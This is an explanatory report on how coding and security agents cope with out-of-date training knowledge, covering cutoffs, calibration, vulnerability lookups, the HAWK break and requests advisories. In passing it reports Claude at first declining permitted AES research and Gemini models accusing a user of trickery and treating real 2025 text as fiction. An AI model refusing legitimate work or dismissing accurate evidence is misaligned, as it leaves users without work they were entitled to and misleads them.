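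Adding more text to the prompt can also introduce errors. *Beyond the Syntax* (2026) had models write rules for detecting network attacks. When the prompt included exploit code, the share of rules with invented details rose from 2.81% to 12.91%. The study suggests the models were repeating details, such as internet addresses, from detection rules they had memorised in training. A person checking an agent's triage should therefore look for details that don't appear in the supplied documents.

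### Flaws that code review can and cannot find

An agent reviewing a proposed change can see the changed lines and usually the rest of the project. Some flaws, such as user input pasted into a database query, are entirely visible in that code, so a newer training cutoff does not help the agent find them. Khare and colleagues, cited by Al Haddad and colleagues, found that models were good at detecting such self-contained flaws.

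*Patch-to-PoC* (2026) measured how much the model's cutoff matters when the evidence is in the code. An agent without internet access had to reproduce 100 Linux kernel bugs by writing programs that triggered them. At its highest reasoning setting, it reproduced 58.6% of the 58 bugs patched before the cutoff and 52.4% of the 42 patched afterwards, a difference of two or three bugs. The sample is too small to rule out a moderate effect, but the agent clearly wasn't just repeating exploits it had learned in training.

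A benchmark that uses well-known vulnerabilities can overstate how well a model reviews code, because the model may recognise the code and recall its flaw. *JavaVulBench* (2026), a collection of vulnerable Java code, therefore separates vulnerabilities published before each model's cutoff from those published after it. Results on the later group are a better guide to how the model will perform on code that nobody has written about yet.

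Other flaws are in the project's dependencies. A program that uses cryptography 41.0.3 can crash on a malformed certificate file even if the program's own code is correct. To report this, the model needs to know which version the project installs, which it can read in the lockfile, and that this version has a flaw, which it can only get from memory or from a lookup. If it has neither, its review will look the same as a review of a safe version.

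With the advisory in the prompt, the agent can search the project for the affected function and check whether strangers can supply the certificate files, as well as compare version numbers. If strangers can't supply the files, the upgrade is less urgent. A model that doesn't know about the flaw has no reason to run this search.

An agent could also find the flaw by reading the library's source code. According to *SoK* (2026), a review of AI in vulnerability research, agents could discover, confirm and patch real vulnerabilities without human help by October 2025. In principle, an agent that reads the code does not need to remember advisories and can find flaws that nobody has reported. But analysing every package's code for every proposed change would take far more work than checking versions against a database, and could still miss a flaw that the database lists.

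### Advice on encryption and signatures

Advice about cryptography usually ages slowly, but a single discovery can overturn it. HAWK is a digital signature method designed to withstand attacks by future quantum computers. Digital signatures show who produced a piece of data and that nobody has changed it since. On 14 May 2026, NIST's *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures* (2026) announced that HAWK was still a candidate to become a US standard.

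HAWK's security depends on lattices, which are regular grids of points in a space with very many dimensions. HAWK disguises a highly structured lattice, and an attacker has to recognise the original shape. Van Gent and Pulles (2025), in *HAWK*, proved that knowing a nontrivial automorphism of the lattice, a symmetry that maps it onto itself, would make this much easier, but their proof did not provide a way to find one.

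Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported on 28 July that Claude Mythos Preview had found a weakness in HAWK. The work took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000, with occasional guidance from an Anthropic researcher. For HAWK-256, the smallest version, the expected number of steps to recover a secret key fell from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions are still impractical to attack, but they need keys twice as long to provide the security their designers promised.

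HAWK's designers withdrew it about 17 hours after the public announcement, according to the security company Qtonic Quantum (2026). Every known training cutoff in the first section's table is earlier than that. GPT-6.2 Astra's training data, for example, ends on 18 May 2026, four days after NIST advanced HAWK, and OpenAI released the model sixteen weeks after the withdrawal. Claude Fable 5.2's cutoff is in June, so its training data also predates the public report of what another Claude model had found. Without a lookup, both models would probably describe HAWK as an unbroken candidate.

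A cautious answer from memory would still have been safe. NIST had advanced HAWK while warning that it needed "a more complete understanding" of the method's relatively new security assumptions. *Announcement of the 3rd Round Onramp Candidates* (Mattsson and Apon, 2026) discusses that statement. A model could also have learned about the 2025 proof. In both early July and August, the sensible recommendation was to use an existing standard and wait for the evaluation to finish. No production software used HAWK, so outdated advice would mainly have misled people building prototypes or planning future products.

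An agent that knew only that someone had broken HAWK could also give bad advice. Léo Ducas, one of HAWK's designers, says in Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) that it can still be used securely, but is then too inefficient to compete. The attack doesn't affect the lattice-based methods that NIST has already standardised, so an agent that generalised from HAWK to those methods might advise a company to abandon sound encryption.

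The opening lines of NIST's official page, *Round 3 Additional Signatures*, still refer to nine candidates as of the 13 October 2026 update, and HAWK's withdrawal is mentioned only in the HAWK entry. An agent that reads only the opening lines could conclude that all nine are still under consideration, even though it checked the current page.

Anthropic's other experiment shows how settled opinion in the training data can affect a model's decisions. Researchers asked Claude to improve on known attacks against AES, the most widely used encryption method for stored and transmitted data. At first the model would not pursue the task, and its output described better attacks as impossible because AES had been studied so much. After further prompting, it found an attack on a weakened version of AES, with 7 of the usual 10 rounds, that was 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best. Full AES remains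 secure, so the standard advice to use it still holds, but the model's initial reason for not looking was wrong.

Most bad cryptographic advice from models probably has little to do with new discoveries. *CIPHER* (2026) tested seven models on writing cryptographic code and found at least one flaw in 74.2% of the answers to neutral requests. Asking explicitly for secure code lowered this only to 71.7% (from 90.2% to 88.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5). Such reminders also help very little with old version numbers.

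A sound method can also be implemented badly. Before Mythos Preview found the attack on HAWK, it found programming errors in several major cryptographic libraries. An agent that recommends AES therefore also has to recommend a library and version, and that choice depends on current advisories even when the advice to use AES doesn't.

### Vulnerabilities in the agent's own software

An agent also depends on the program that runs its model, such as vLLM, which many companies use to run models on their own servers. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-53923*, an entry in a Croatian vulnerability database, describes a High-severity flaw in vLLM that could expose one customer's data to another.

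The flaw is in how vLLM handles GGUF, a file format for compressed models. When vLLM expands the compressed numbers, it reserves enough graphics memory for the whole result but doesn't clear it. Because of an arithmetic error, it fills only part of that memory. The rest keeps its old contents, which on a shared server may include data from other people's requests. The flaw affects versions from 0.5.5 until 0.23.1rc0, which fixes it.

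GPT-OSS-120B, an open model that can run on vLLM, came out in 2025. The flaw has a 2026 CVE number, so the model's training data could not have included it. If a user asks an agent built on this model whether the agent's server is safe, the answer also depends on which version of vLLM is running and whether it uses GGUF files, and the prompt normally includes neither fact.

An agent on the same machine as the server may be able to run a command that shows the server's version and then compare it with an advisory. An agent that reaches its model through a cloud service usually can't see the server, so its user has to rely on the provider to install the fix.

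## Whether a model can tell that its knowledge is out of date

An agent with access to current data still has to decide when to look something up. In the React example, GPT-5.4 would have had good reason to check version 19.1.0 if its reasoning had accounted for the date (March 2026), the end of its training data (August 2025) and the fact that advisories against a package like React can appear in any week, and if it had then lowered its confidence that 19.1.0 was still safe. Researchers have mostly tested these abilities separately, and more often on share prices, office holders and addresses than on software.

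### Knowing today's date

A model has no clock, so if it is asked for the current year and the prompt doesn't give the date, it usually names a year near the end of its training data. Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, traced this answer largely to post-training. When they added 200 to every year in the post-training examples of OLMo2-1B, a small open model, it gave the current year as 2223.

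Many developers avoid the problem by putting the date in the prompt. Open models come with a chat template, code that turns the user's messages into the model's input. *The Date You Didn't Set* (Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh, 2026) reports that the templates of models from Meta, Mistral, IBM and OpenAI, among others, add a date, usually from the computer's clock. Closed services can add the date on their own servers. In *Dating the Model*, Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues (2026) left GPT-5.1's system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a user's messages) empty, and the model still gave the correct date. An agent that can run commands can also get the date from the operating system.

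Telling a model the date corrects its answers about the date, but its other output may still reflect the time of training. Van Adrichem and colleagues tested this with verb tenses. A model that continues "In 2021 there" with "was" rather than "will" treats 2021 as past. They put a target year in the system prompt of a version of OLMo2-1B trained to use such prompts. It gave the right year for 94.6% of 351 targets, but its verb tenses matched the target only 1.7% of the time. The best of the larger models they tested, Qwen3.5-27B, gave the right year every time and matched the tenses for 53.3% of targets. The targets ran from 1900 to 2250, so most were much further from the training data than an agent's real date would be.

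Telling a model the date can also change its answers to questions that have nothing to do with time. Zahran and colleagues gave six open models the same questions with various dates from 2024 to 2026. Between two such dates, a median of 6.6% of answers switched between right and wrong, though the changes mostly cancelled out, so overall accuracy moved by only about two percentage points. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found larger differences in mathematics, up to 14 points between a model's best and worst dates in 2024. Tests of an agent should therefore use the same date if their results will be compared, but an agent in use needs the actual date.

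In a long session, the date at the start of the prompt goes out of date too. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025) found that agents' decisions about calling tools fit poorly with how much time has passed in a conversation. *ChronoState* (2026) summarises the resulting errors as relying too long on old context and repeating tool calls unnecessarily. An agent making the first error could have looked up the fix for React2Shell on 4 December 2025, reused the result on 12 December, and installed React 19.1.2 the day after the React team announced two new flaws in it.

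### Knowing its own cutoff

People who test trading strategies on past data need to know which outcomes a model has already learned. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, built a benchmark for this from 2,226 dated facts about the US economy between 1999 and 2026, including monthly inflation, share prices and interest-rate decisions. Each model had to pick the correct value from three or four options and, in a separate test, choose between "I know this value" and "I do not know this value". This let the researchers compare the date at which a model's accuracy dropped with the date at which it stopped choosing "I know this value".

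GPT-5's accuracy and its claims of knowledge both lasted until the third quarter of 2024, in line with its stated cutoff of September 2024. Llama-3.3-70B did much worse. Its accuracy fell to the level of guessing after the second quarter of 2021, but it kept claiming knowledge until the first quarter of 2023, and its stated cutoff is even later, December 2023. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.2 claimed knowledge for one quarter too long, although GPT-4o's gap grew to six quarters when the researchers changed the threshold for a drop. These dates apply to economic figures, and the models' knowledge of software may end earlier or later.

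A model that places its cutoff too late will skip lookups it needs, while placing it too early wastes a little time on looking up some things it already knows. Pęzik and colleagues note that a model that gives too early a cutoff when asked may still invent details of events from long after its training.

The simplest solution is for the developer to put the model's cutoff in the prompt, as the Llama 3.2 chat template does on the line above the current date. The effective cutoff for software packages is a better date to give a security agent, if someone has measured it. The model can then subtract the cutoff from the current date to calculate the age of its knowledge, but it still has to take that age into account in its decision.

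### Knowing which facts change

FreshQA, a set of 600 questions that Vu and colleagues published in 2024, was an early benchmark that separated fast-changing answers from slow-changing ones. In *Will It Still Be True Tomorrow?* (2025), Pletenev, Marina and colleagues asked whether models could make a similar distinction themselves. They collected 4,757 questions in seven languages, mostly from users of a chat assistant, and had linguists label each one "evergreen" if its answer stays the same or "mutable" if it changes.

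Twelve models then classified a test set of these questions. On a scale where 1 is perfect and random guessing gets 0.637, Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.875, GPT-4.1 scored 0.807 and the weakest model, a version of Phi-3, scored 0.366. A small classifier that the researchers trained for the task did best, with 0.906. It had the most trouble with superlatives. For example, it treated "Which tea is the healthiest?" as having a permanent answer.

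The models' uncertainty, measured from the probabilities of the tokens they wrote, was a much weaker guide. Across eleven models, the correlation between uncertainty and whether a question was mutable never exceeded 0.35, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. A rule that triggers a lookup whenever the model is unsure would therefore miss many answers that expire.

Pletenev and colleagues also recorded whether GPT-4o chose to search the web on each of 400 of the questions. The human labels and the classifier's predictions each had a correlation of at least 0.66 with its searches, while no measure of uncertainty had a correlation above 0.36. So GPT-4o already searched more when the answer was likely to change, which may be because of its training or a separate rule at OpenAI.

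Coding tasks give a model fewer signs that the answer may change. "Who is the current attorney general?" contains the word "current", but "Write a script that downloads this page" has no similar clue, even though the agent has to choose a version of the Python library requests to write it. A yes-or-no label for whether an answer may change is also too coarse for security work, because some security facts change over years and others overnight. A developer can avoid relying on the model's judgement by listing the kinds of fact that always need a lookup, such as package versions, advisories and KEV status.

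### Lowering confidence

Calibration is the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right. If a model is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Kadavath and colleagues' *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) is a well-known early study of whether models can judge their own answers.

An answer about software can be right at the cutoff and wrong a year later, so a test of calibration about freshness has to record the age of the knowledge as well as the model's confidence. Suppose a tester collects versions that three models consider free of known vulnerabilities, and checks 100 of them at each of four times after the cutoff. The numbers below are invented:

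| Months after cutoff | Versions still free of known vulnerabilities | Confidence of model A | Confidence of model B | Confidence of model C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 95 of 100 | 95% | 78% | 95% |
| 6 | 84 of 100 | 95% | 78% | 85% |
| 12 | 75 of 100 | 95% | 78% | 75% |
| 24 | 59 of 100 | 95% | 78% | 60% |
| Average gap, in percentage points | | 17 | 11 | Less than 1 |

Model A starts out well calibrated, but its confidence doesn't fall as time passes. Model C's confidence falls at about the right rate. Model B shows why expected calibration error, the usual measure, is unsuitable. This measure groups answers by confidence, finds the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps. All of model B's answers fall into one group, with 78% confidence and 78% accuracy, so its error is close to zero. But its confidence doesn't indicate which versions need checking,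 a problem that shows up when the answers are grouped by age instead.

Some models become more cautious about recent events. *TiEBe* (2025), a benchmark on notable events around the world, found that models were less accurate on events from 2023 to 2025 and that most of them refused to answer questions about those events more often. In Qian and colleagues' test, GPT-5 chose "I do not know" for nearly every fact from after its knowledge cutoff. GPT-4o did so for 97%, DeepSeek-V3.2 for 96% and Llama-3.3-70B for 78%.

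These results are encouraging, but every question in that test named a month. A model could compare "June 2025" with its cutoff and conclude that it lacked the answer. The entry requests==2.31.0 contains no date, and the relevant event is a new advisory that isn't in the model's training data.

GPT-5 mostly erred toward caution on facts from before its cutoff. It picked the right value for 76% of the facts that it couldn't get right by repeating the previous month's figure, but marked only 38% of all the facts as known. When it marked a fact as known, it was right 95% of the time. In a security agent, this pattern would cause extra lookups, which use few resources. Llama-3.3-70B was right only 58% of the time when it marked a fact as known.

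Changing a prompt's wording can alter a model's claims about what it knows without altering its knowledge. When Qian and colleagues told GPT-5 to answer as if it were the end of the month before each event, the share of answers in which it claimed to already know the outcome fell from 39% to 1%, while its accuracy barely changed, from 76% to 75%. A system that searches only when the model reports not knowing something could therefore behave very differently after a small edit to the prompt.

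Uncertainty measured from token probabilities doesn't reliably identify outdated answers either. In *The Geometry of Forgetting*, Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) asked six small open models about positions that change hands, such as football coach, head of government and company owner. They scored each method by how often it ranked an outdated fact as more suspicious than a current one, so guessing would score 0.5. The existing methods averaged between 0.49 and 0.57. A filter that rejected the most uncertain answers still let through 55% of the outdated ones, and the models gave 31% of the outdated answers with more confidence than the typical correct answer.

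Elbadry and colleagues got much better results, 0.83 to 0.95, with a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity while the model answers. Since the change came after training, the probe presumably picks up signs that a fact was likely to change. They suggest that one sign is how much weight the model gave to other possible holders of the position. A developer could use such a probe to trigger lookups, but only with access to the model's internal activity, which rules out most closed models. The six models had cutoffs between 2022 and 2024, and the researchers did not test the method on package versions.

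### When a lookup is worth the cost

A simple rule can use whatever estimate is available. An agent should look up a fact when

chance that the fact has changed × loss if it has > cost of looking it up

If new advisories against a package arrive at a constant average rate of r per month, the chance of at least one in t months is 1 − e^(−rt). At an illustrative rate of 2% a month, a version last known to be safe 12 months ago has a 1 − e^(−0.24), or about 21%, chance of a new advisory. The chance is 11% after 6 months and 38% after 24. The invented figures in the calibration table start at 95% and fall at this 2% monthly rate.

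If a project uses 50 packages, each with the same rate and independent of the others, the chance of at least one new advisory in a year is 1 − e^(−12), or more than 99.99%. Real rates vary between packages, and advisories can come in clusters, as React's three did in December 2025.

Suppose a lookup costs one cent and installing a vulnerable version causes an average loss of $100. The lookup is worthwhile once the chance of a new advisory exceeds 0.01%. At a rate of 2% a month, the chance passes that level in less than four hours. No model's knowledge is that recent, so the agent should always look up package versions, and its calibration hardly matters.

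Research on search agents often treats unnecessary searches as a fault. *Search Wisely* (2025) counts a search as unnecessary if the agent could have reached the same answer from what it already had, and as missing if a step without one gives the wrong answer. It identifies unnecessary searches by having the agent answer again without searching and checking whether the answer stays the same. This measure doesn't suit security checks. In the 12-month example, 79 of 100 lookups would confirm that the version had no new advisory, and the measure would count all 79 as unnecessary, even though nobody could have known in advance which 21 would find a problem.

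*Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) found that search made models more accurate on questions with an answer, but less likely to decline questions without one. The effect was stronger in reasoning models and when the search results were noisy. A question about a made-up CVE number has no answer, but a web search may return pages about a similar number, which the model then uses to write a plausible description. Models declined more often when the results showed that there was no answer, which supports using a database that can return "not found".

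Calibration still matters when a lookup is impossible or impractical. An agent without network access can help most by listing the versions it couldn't check and giving the date its knowledge ends. Calibration also matters when a request is vague. The answer to "Is our server secure?" may depend on hundreds of facts that could have changed, and the agent has to choose which to check first.

Some facts aren't in any database, for example whether specialists still trust a new signature method such as HAWK. Finding out might take a person an hour of reading and cost perhaps $100. If outdated advice would cost $1,000, the reading is worthwhile once the chance that the answer has changed exceeds 10%. If that chance grows by about 2% a month, it reaches 10% in about five months, so a model that misjudged the age of its knowledge by half a year could easily make the wrong choice about whether to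 check.

### Knowledge that a model has but doesn't use

The decision rule so far assumes that the version was safe at the model's cutoff, but some versions already had vulnerabilities by then. The choice of cryptography 41.0.3, for example, doesn't seem new or uncertain, so even a model that has the correct date and cutoff could skip the lookup as unnecessary.

The formula can include this risk. If q is the chance that the version had a known vulnerability at the cutoff, the chance that it has one now is 1 − (1 − q) × e^(−rt). With q at 30% and the same rate of 2%, the chance is 30% on the day of the cutoff and 45% a year later. An agent that considers only the age of its knowledge would estimate 0% and 21% for the same two dates. Most of the CVEs in PinTrace were public before the models' cutoffs, so for a fairly new model, vulnerabilities known at the cutoff are probably the larger part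 of the risk.

A model can have new knowledge and still answer from the old. On 1 July 2025, Vietnam reduced its 63 provinces to 34, which changed many addresses at once. Phan and Nguyen (2026), in *ViAdminShift*, tested 67 models and found at least 20 that knew about the reform. When they asked those 20 models about old addresses without giving a date, 14 gave only the new province at most 11% of the time. Adding a date from after the reform raised this to as much as 100%.

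*Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) found a milder version of this in four open models without post-training. According to Phan and Nguyen's summary, the models favored a former office holder over the current one in 4% to 10% of cases, even though they had learned about both. Adding a line with the date corrected 61% to 81% of these errors.

Where the date appears also matters. With extended reasoning off and today's date in the system prompt, 10 of 12 models gave only the old province for at least 68% of addresses. With reasoning on and a phrase such as "as of [date]" in the question, seven of eight models never gave only the old province. Phan and Nguyen ran each model once on 80 addresses and chose this comparison after seeing their main results, so the exact figures are less reliable than the general pattern. Many chat templates put the date in the system prompt, which seems to be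 the less effective place.

Researchers could easily test the same change on software by adding "as of 5 December 2026" to a request for package versions. The result is hard to predict because the Vietnamese reform was a single, heavily reported event with official replacements for the old provinces, whereas a model may have seen an advisory for one Python release only a few times. Other additions to the prompt hardly helped in tests by Cipollone and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues. Adding a date takes little effort, but it can't replace a lookup.

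### When memory and evidence disagree

An agent may reject current information even after looking it up or receiving it from a user. *FALSE BUG*, a 2025 post on the forum of the code editor Cursor, describes a case involving BugBot, Cursor's automated code reviewer. A developer had changed the name of an Anthropic model in a program to claude-sonnet-4-20250514. BugBot reported that the name was invalid and that "Claude 4" did not exist. The name was correct and contained a date, 14 May 2025. The developer suspected that BugBot ran on an older model and that its prompt didn't include the current date. If a reviewer made the same mistake about a security upgrade, a developer who trusted the comment would restore the vulnerable version.

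Some models have rejected the correct date. In *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, a user reports that the model's reasoning during a coding task in April 2025 described dates in 2025 as far in the future and blamed the computer's clock. Storyboard18's *Google's Gemini 3 fell into 'temporal shock'* (2025) reports that on 17 November 2025, the day before Gemini 3's release, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy told the model that it was 2025, and it accused him of trickery. According to Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025*, Gemini 3's pretraining data went only through 2024 and it had no internet access at first. It accepted the date once it could search.

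*Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* reports that Gemini 3, when asked to edit a nonfiction newsletter about recent events in AI, treated the text as fiction in its reasoning because it was set in 2025. A security agent that treated an advisory as fiction might summarise it correctly but not act on it. All of these are single reports, so they show that the error happens but not how often.

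*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) compares two well-known studies that found very different rates at which models follow the text in front of them. Longpre and colleagues (2021) replaced names in a passage with different ones, and the models kept their memorised answers 47% of the time. Xie and colleagues (2024) supplied fluent text supporting a different answer, and models followed it 96% of the time. *Three Regimes* attributes the difference to the quality of the evidence. An agent may therefore be more likely to accept a new version number if the tool also returns the advisory that explains it.

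*Task Matters* (2025) found that models were more likely to rely on memory when the supplied text was less plausible. This could be a problem when version numbers jump. React's move from 19.1.0 to 19.1.2 looks natural, but a MySQL connector's jump from 9.7.0 to 26.7.0 looks like a mistake. In Sharma and colleagues' test, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found the 26.7.0 connector and chose the older release, although it gave predictability as its reason.

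A model that always followed the supplied text would also follow text that is wrong. *Three Regimes* cites a test in which GPT-5.2's accuracy on questions it was supposed to answer from memory fell from 89.2% to 33.7% when the prompt included plausible text that contradicted the correct answer. A false but well-written advisory could presumably override a model's correct knowledge in the same way.

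Search results can also contradict each other. Phan and Nguyen gave models one passage from before the Vietnamese reform and one from after it. Small models that didn't know about the reform gave outdated answers to 14–30% of the questions, compared with 0–5% for five models that did know. The five also differed from the others in size or developer, so knowing about the reform may not explain the whole difference. An agent searching the web for a React2Shell fix faces a similar conflict, because some pages recommend version 19.1.2 and later pages warn against it. If a vulnerability was disclosed after the model's training cutoff, the model has to compare the pages' dates to decide which to trust.

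Models find it harder to apply new information in code than to repeat it. *When LLMs Lag Behind* gave eleven models a description of a recent change to a Python library and asked for code that used it. The models adopted the change in 74.64% of cases, but only 42.55% of the code that adopted it ran. Adding the full documentation raised the share that ran to 66.36%. Asking models to reason step by step or to check their own code against the documentation added about 11 points, and the self-check contributed more of the gain.

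Among the cases where a model did not adopt the change, 42.1% left the new function out and 16.4% used the old one, so reverting to old code explains only some of the failures. The models, which included CodeLlama and GPT-4o mini, are much less capable than those of late 2026. Copying a version number from an advisory is also much easier than writing code for an unfamiliar function, so an agent would probably use a version it looked up more often than these models adopted the changes. But a major upgrade can require both, and an agent that can't get the project running with the safe version may go back to the vulnerable one.

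## Looking up current vulnerability data

An agent can send a package's name and version to a database and get back the vulnerabilities that are public on that day, so it doesn't have to rely on what its model learned in training. For example, OSV lists three flaws in requests 2.31.0, the version that made up 75% of the answers for that library in PinTrace. These flaws became public in May 2024, June 2025 and March 2026.

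### Querying the database

The agent first needs the package's name, its ecosystem and the installed version. The name must be the registry name, which can differ from the name Python code imports. The version should come from the lockfile or the installed packages, because a range such as requests>=2.28 in the manifest doesn't show which release the project runs.

The ecosystem matters because Linux distributions publish their own copies of many packages under their own version numbers. One of the three flaws, CVE-2026-25645, is fixed in version 2.33.0 on PyPI. BellSoft's *CVE-2026-25645* lists it as fixed in Alpaquita Linux's package 2.28.1-r5, apparently because the fix was added to an older release. An agent that compared this number with PyPI's 2.33.0 would report a flaw that is no longer there. Debian's *CVE-2026-25645* lists Debian's higher-numbered 2.32.5 package as vulnerable.

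For the PyPI release, the agent sends OSV this query:

```
{"package": {"name": "requests", "ecosystem": "PyPI"}, "version": "2.31.0"}
```

Small errors in writing a query or reading the response can mislead an agent. According to OSV's *POST /v1/query*, values are case-sensitive, so the ecosystem has to be "PyPI" and not "pypi". OSV also splits a response into pages if it contains more than 1,000 vulnerabilities or takes longer than 20 seconds. In rare cases a page contains only a token for requesting the next one, and an agent that took this for an empty result would wrongly report the version as clean. A misspelled package name can also look clean because the database has nothing under that name, so the agent should confirm in the registry that the package and version exist.

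### Three flaws in requests 2.31.0

OSV's *GHSA-9wx4-h78v-vm56* (2024) describes CVE-2024-35195, a flaw in how the Python library `requests` checks website certificates, which prove a site's identity. If a program turns off the check for the first request in a session, later requests to the same site may skip it too, even when the program explicitly turns it back on. An attacker on the network could then read or alter the traffic.

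The credentials flaw in OSV's *GHSA-9hjg-9r4m-mvj7* (2025) involves .netrc, a file that stores users' website logins. A specially crafted web address can make the requests library send those logins to someone else. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2275* (2026) covers a flaw in extract_zipped_paths(), which unpacks archives into temporary files with predictable names, so another user of the same computer can put a malicious file there first. All three flaws have medium severity.

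OSV collects records from several databases, so an agent has to merge duplicates before it counts flaws. OSV's *CVE-2024-47081* (2025) describes the credentials flaw again and lists the GitHub identifier as an alias. Records can also give the range of affected versions in different forms. OSV's *CVE-2026-25645* identifies the fix for the temporary-file flaw by a code commit, while the PYSEC record gives a release number that the agent can compare directly.

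Each of the three PyPI ranges starts at the earliest release and ends just before the fixed one. Version 2.31.0 is lower than all three fixed versions, so all three flaws affect it. The agent has to compare the parts of a version as numbers, because a script that sorts versions as text would put 2.9.2 after 2.32.0 and treat a much older release as fixed. OSV also lists every affected version by name, which avoids this problem.

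The table shows which flaws three models could have learned about in training. The last row gives the lowest usable upgrade that each model would classify as safe if it used all the information public before its cutoff.

| Flaw | Published | Fixed in | Gemini 3.1 Pro (January 2025) | GPT-5.4 (August 2025) | GPT-6.2 Astra (May 2026) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Certificate | 20 May 2024 | 2.32.0 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
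| Credentials | 9 June 2025 | 2.32.4 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Temporary file | 25 March 2026 | 2.33.0 | No | No | Yes |
| Lowest upgrade that seems safe | | | 2.32.2 | 2.32.4 | 2.33.0 |

Even if they recalled their training data perfectly, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 would recommend a release with a known flaw. But the certificate flaw was public before the listed cutoffs of nine of the ten models in PinTrace (all but Kimi-K2.5), and 2.31.0 was still by far their most common answer.

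The year in a CVE number can be earlier than the year the flaw became public, so it doesn't reliably show whether a model could have learned about the flaw. The credentials flaw has a 2024 number but became public in June 2025. An agent running on Gemini 3.1 Pro might assume that its January 2025 cutoff covers every CVE with a 2024 number, and trust its memory about a flaw disclosed after that cutoff.

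### Choosing and testing the upgrade

Version 2.33.0 is the highest of the three fixed versions, so it is the smallest upgrade that removes all three flaws. An agent that read only the advisory for the certificate flaw would choose 2.32.0, which the maintainers have yanked, or marked as withdrawn. Installers skip a yanked release unless a project specifies that exact version. Safety, a company that sells dependency scanning, says on its *PyPI* page for requests that the maintainers yanked both 2.32.0 and 2.32.1 because of conflicts with the fix for the certificate flaw. OSV's advisory still lists 2.32.0 as the fixed version, so the agent also has to check the registry.

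The agent should then query 2.33.0, because a new release can have its own flaws. React 19.1.2 fixed React2Shell but had two more known vulnerabilities eight days later.

A small upgrade usually breaks less than a large one, but it can still break something. Programs can replace requests' HTTPAdapter, the part that opens connections, with their own code. According to the release notes that Safety reproduces, existing custom adapters need changes to work with a new interface in the 2.32 releases, and users should check whether their adapter has the same certificate flaw. A project could therefore install a fixed version of requests and still skip certificate checks because of its custom adapter.

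Upgrading the requests package may also change the versions of its indirect dependencies, the other packages that it uses, such as urllib3. The agent can read all the versions from the updated lockfile and check them as a batch with OSV's *POST /v1/querybatch*, which accepts many packages in one request. deps.dev, another source of package data, accepts up to 5,000 in a batch.

A lockfile doesn't list copies of a library bundled inside other programs. pip, Python's standard installer, contains a copy of requests, and OpenCVE's *CVE-2024-47081* (2025) lists an Ubuntu security notice for pip as well as one for requests. Upgrading requests in a project doesn't change pip's copy.

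Once the new versions install, the agent runs the project's tests. It should also record the source it queried, the version it checked and the time. A lookup on 24 March 2026 would have missed the temporary-file flaw in version 2.32.5, because OSV's record of it dates from the next day. If the pull request includes the lookup time, a reviewer in April can see that the check needs repeating.

### Lookup, retrieval and web search

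A structured lookup provides only narrow information about one version. Some decisions require the text of an advisory, and others require information that no vulnerability database contains.

| | Structured lookup | Retrieval of advisory text | Open web search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What it answers well | Which known flaws affect this version, and which release fixes them | Whether a flaw matters to this program, and what to do if it can't upgrade | Recent or unusual questions, such as whether experts still trust a signature method |
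| What it costs | One short request, or one batch for a whole project | Keeping the collection of texts current, and longer prompts | Several searches and pages, and time to compare them |
| How it fails | Wrong names or filters produce an empty result | The text is old or concerns a similar flaw | Pages are out of date, incomplete or contradictory |

For the temporary-file flaw, the advisory's text matters more than the version number, because ordinary use of requests is unaffected and only programs that call extract_zipped_paths() directly are vulnerable. Debian's security team searched Debian's code for direct calls, found none, and postponed the fix in one of its older releases. An agent could search a project the same way and, if it finds no direct calls, tell the developer that the upgrade isn't urgent. The advisories also describe workarounds, such as setting the trust_env option to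 False, which stops requests from reading .netrc.

An agent can fetch this text straight from OSV after the lookup identifies the right advisory. Retrieval from a stored collection is riskier because someone has to keep the collection up to date. GitHub's *Vulnerable & High-Risk Package Watchlist*, a file in a public collection of instructions for Copilot, has agents compare lockfiles with a fixed table. For axios, a JavaScript library for web requests, the table lists versions 1.6.0 and later as safe. If a new advisory covered one of those later releases, the table would still list it as safe until somebody edited the file, so the file can go out of date like a model's training data.

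Web search can return pages that omit the fix or contradict themselves. OpenCVE's page on the credentials flaw contains the line "No remediation available yet", although its description includes the instruction to upgrade to 2.32.4. Safety's *PyPi* page hides the affected and fixed versions from readers without an account, and lists 2.32.5 as the latest version of requests. An agent that installed this "latest" version would get the temporary-file flaw.

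Web search is still the best option for a question like the one about HAWK, whose withdrawal NIST mentioned only in one entry of a long page. For package versions, it makes sense to start with a structured lookup, read any matching advisories, and search the web only for what they leave out. Scanners can report different vulnerabilities for the same version, as *A Ground-Truth-Based Evaluation of Vulnerability Detection Across Multiple Ecosystems* (2026) notes, so the agent should name the database it used.

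### How coding agents get this data

GitHub's Copilot cloud agent has automatically checked new dependencies against the GitHub Advisory Database since October 2025. GitHub maintains this database, which supplies many of OSV's records, including those for the certificate and credentials flaws. In June 2026, GitHub extended the check to other agents that work on GitHub, including Claude and OpenAI's Codex (*Security validation for third-party coding agents*, 2026). If the check finds a problem, the agent tries to fix it before finishing the pull request.

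The check runs automatically, so it doesn't depend on the model suspecting that its knowledge is out of date. It is free and on by default, though GitHub's *Configure Copilot coding agent’s validation tools* (2026) explains that a project's administrators can turn it off. GitHub reports that its validation tools have prevented "hundreds of potential security leaks and vulnerabilities", but this total also includes leaked passwords and flaws in the agents' own code, and GitHub doesn't give a separate number for vulnerable dependencies.

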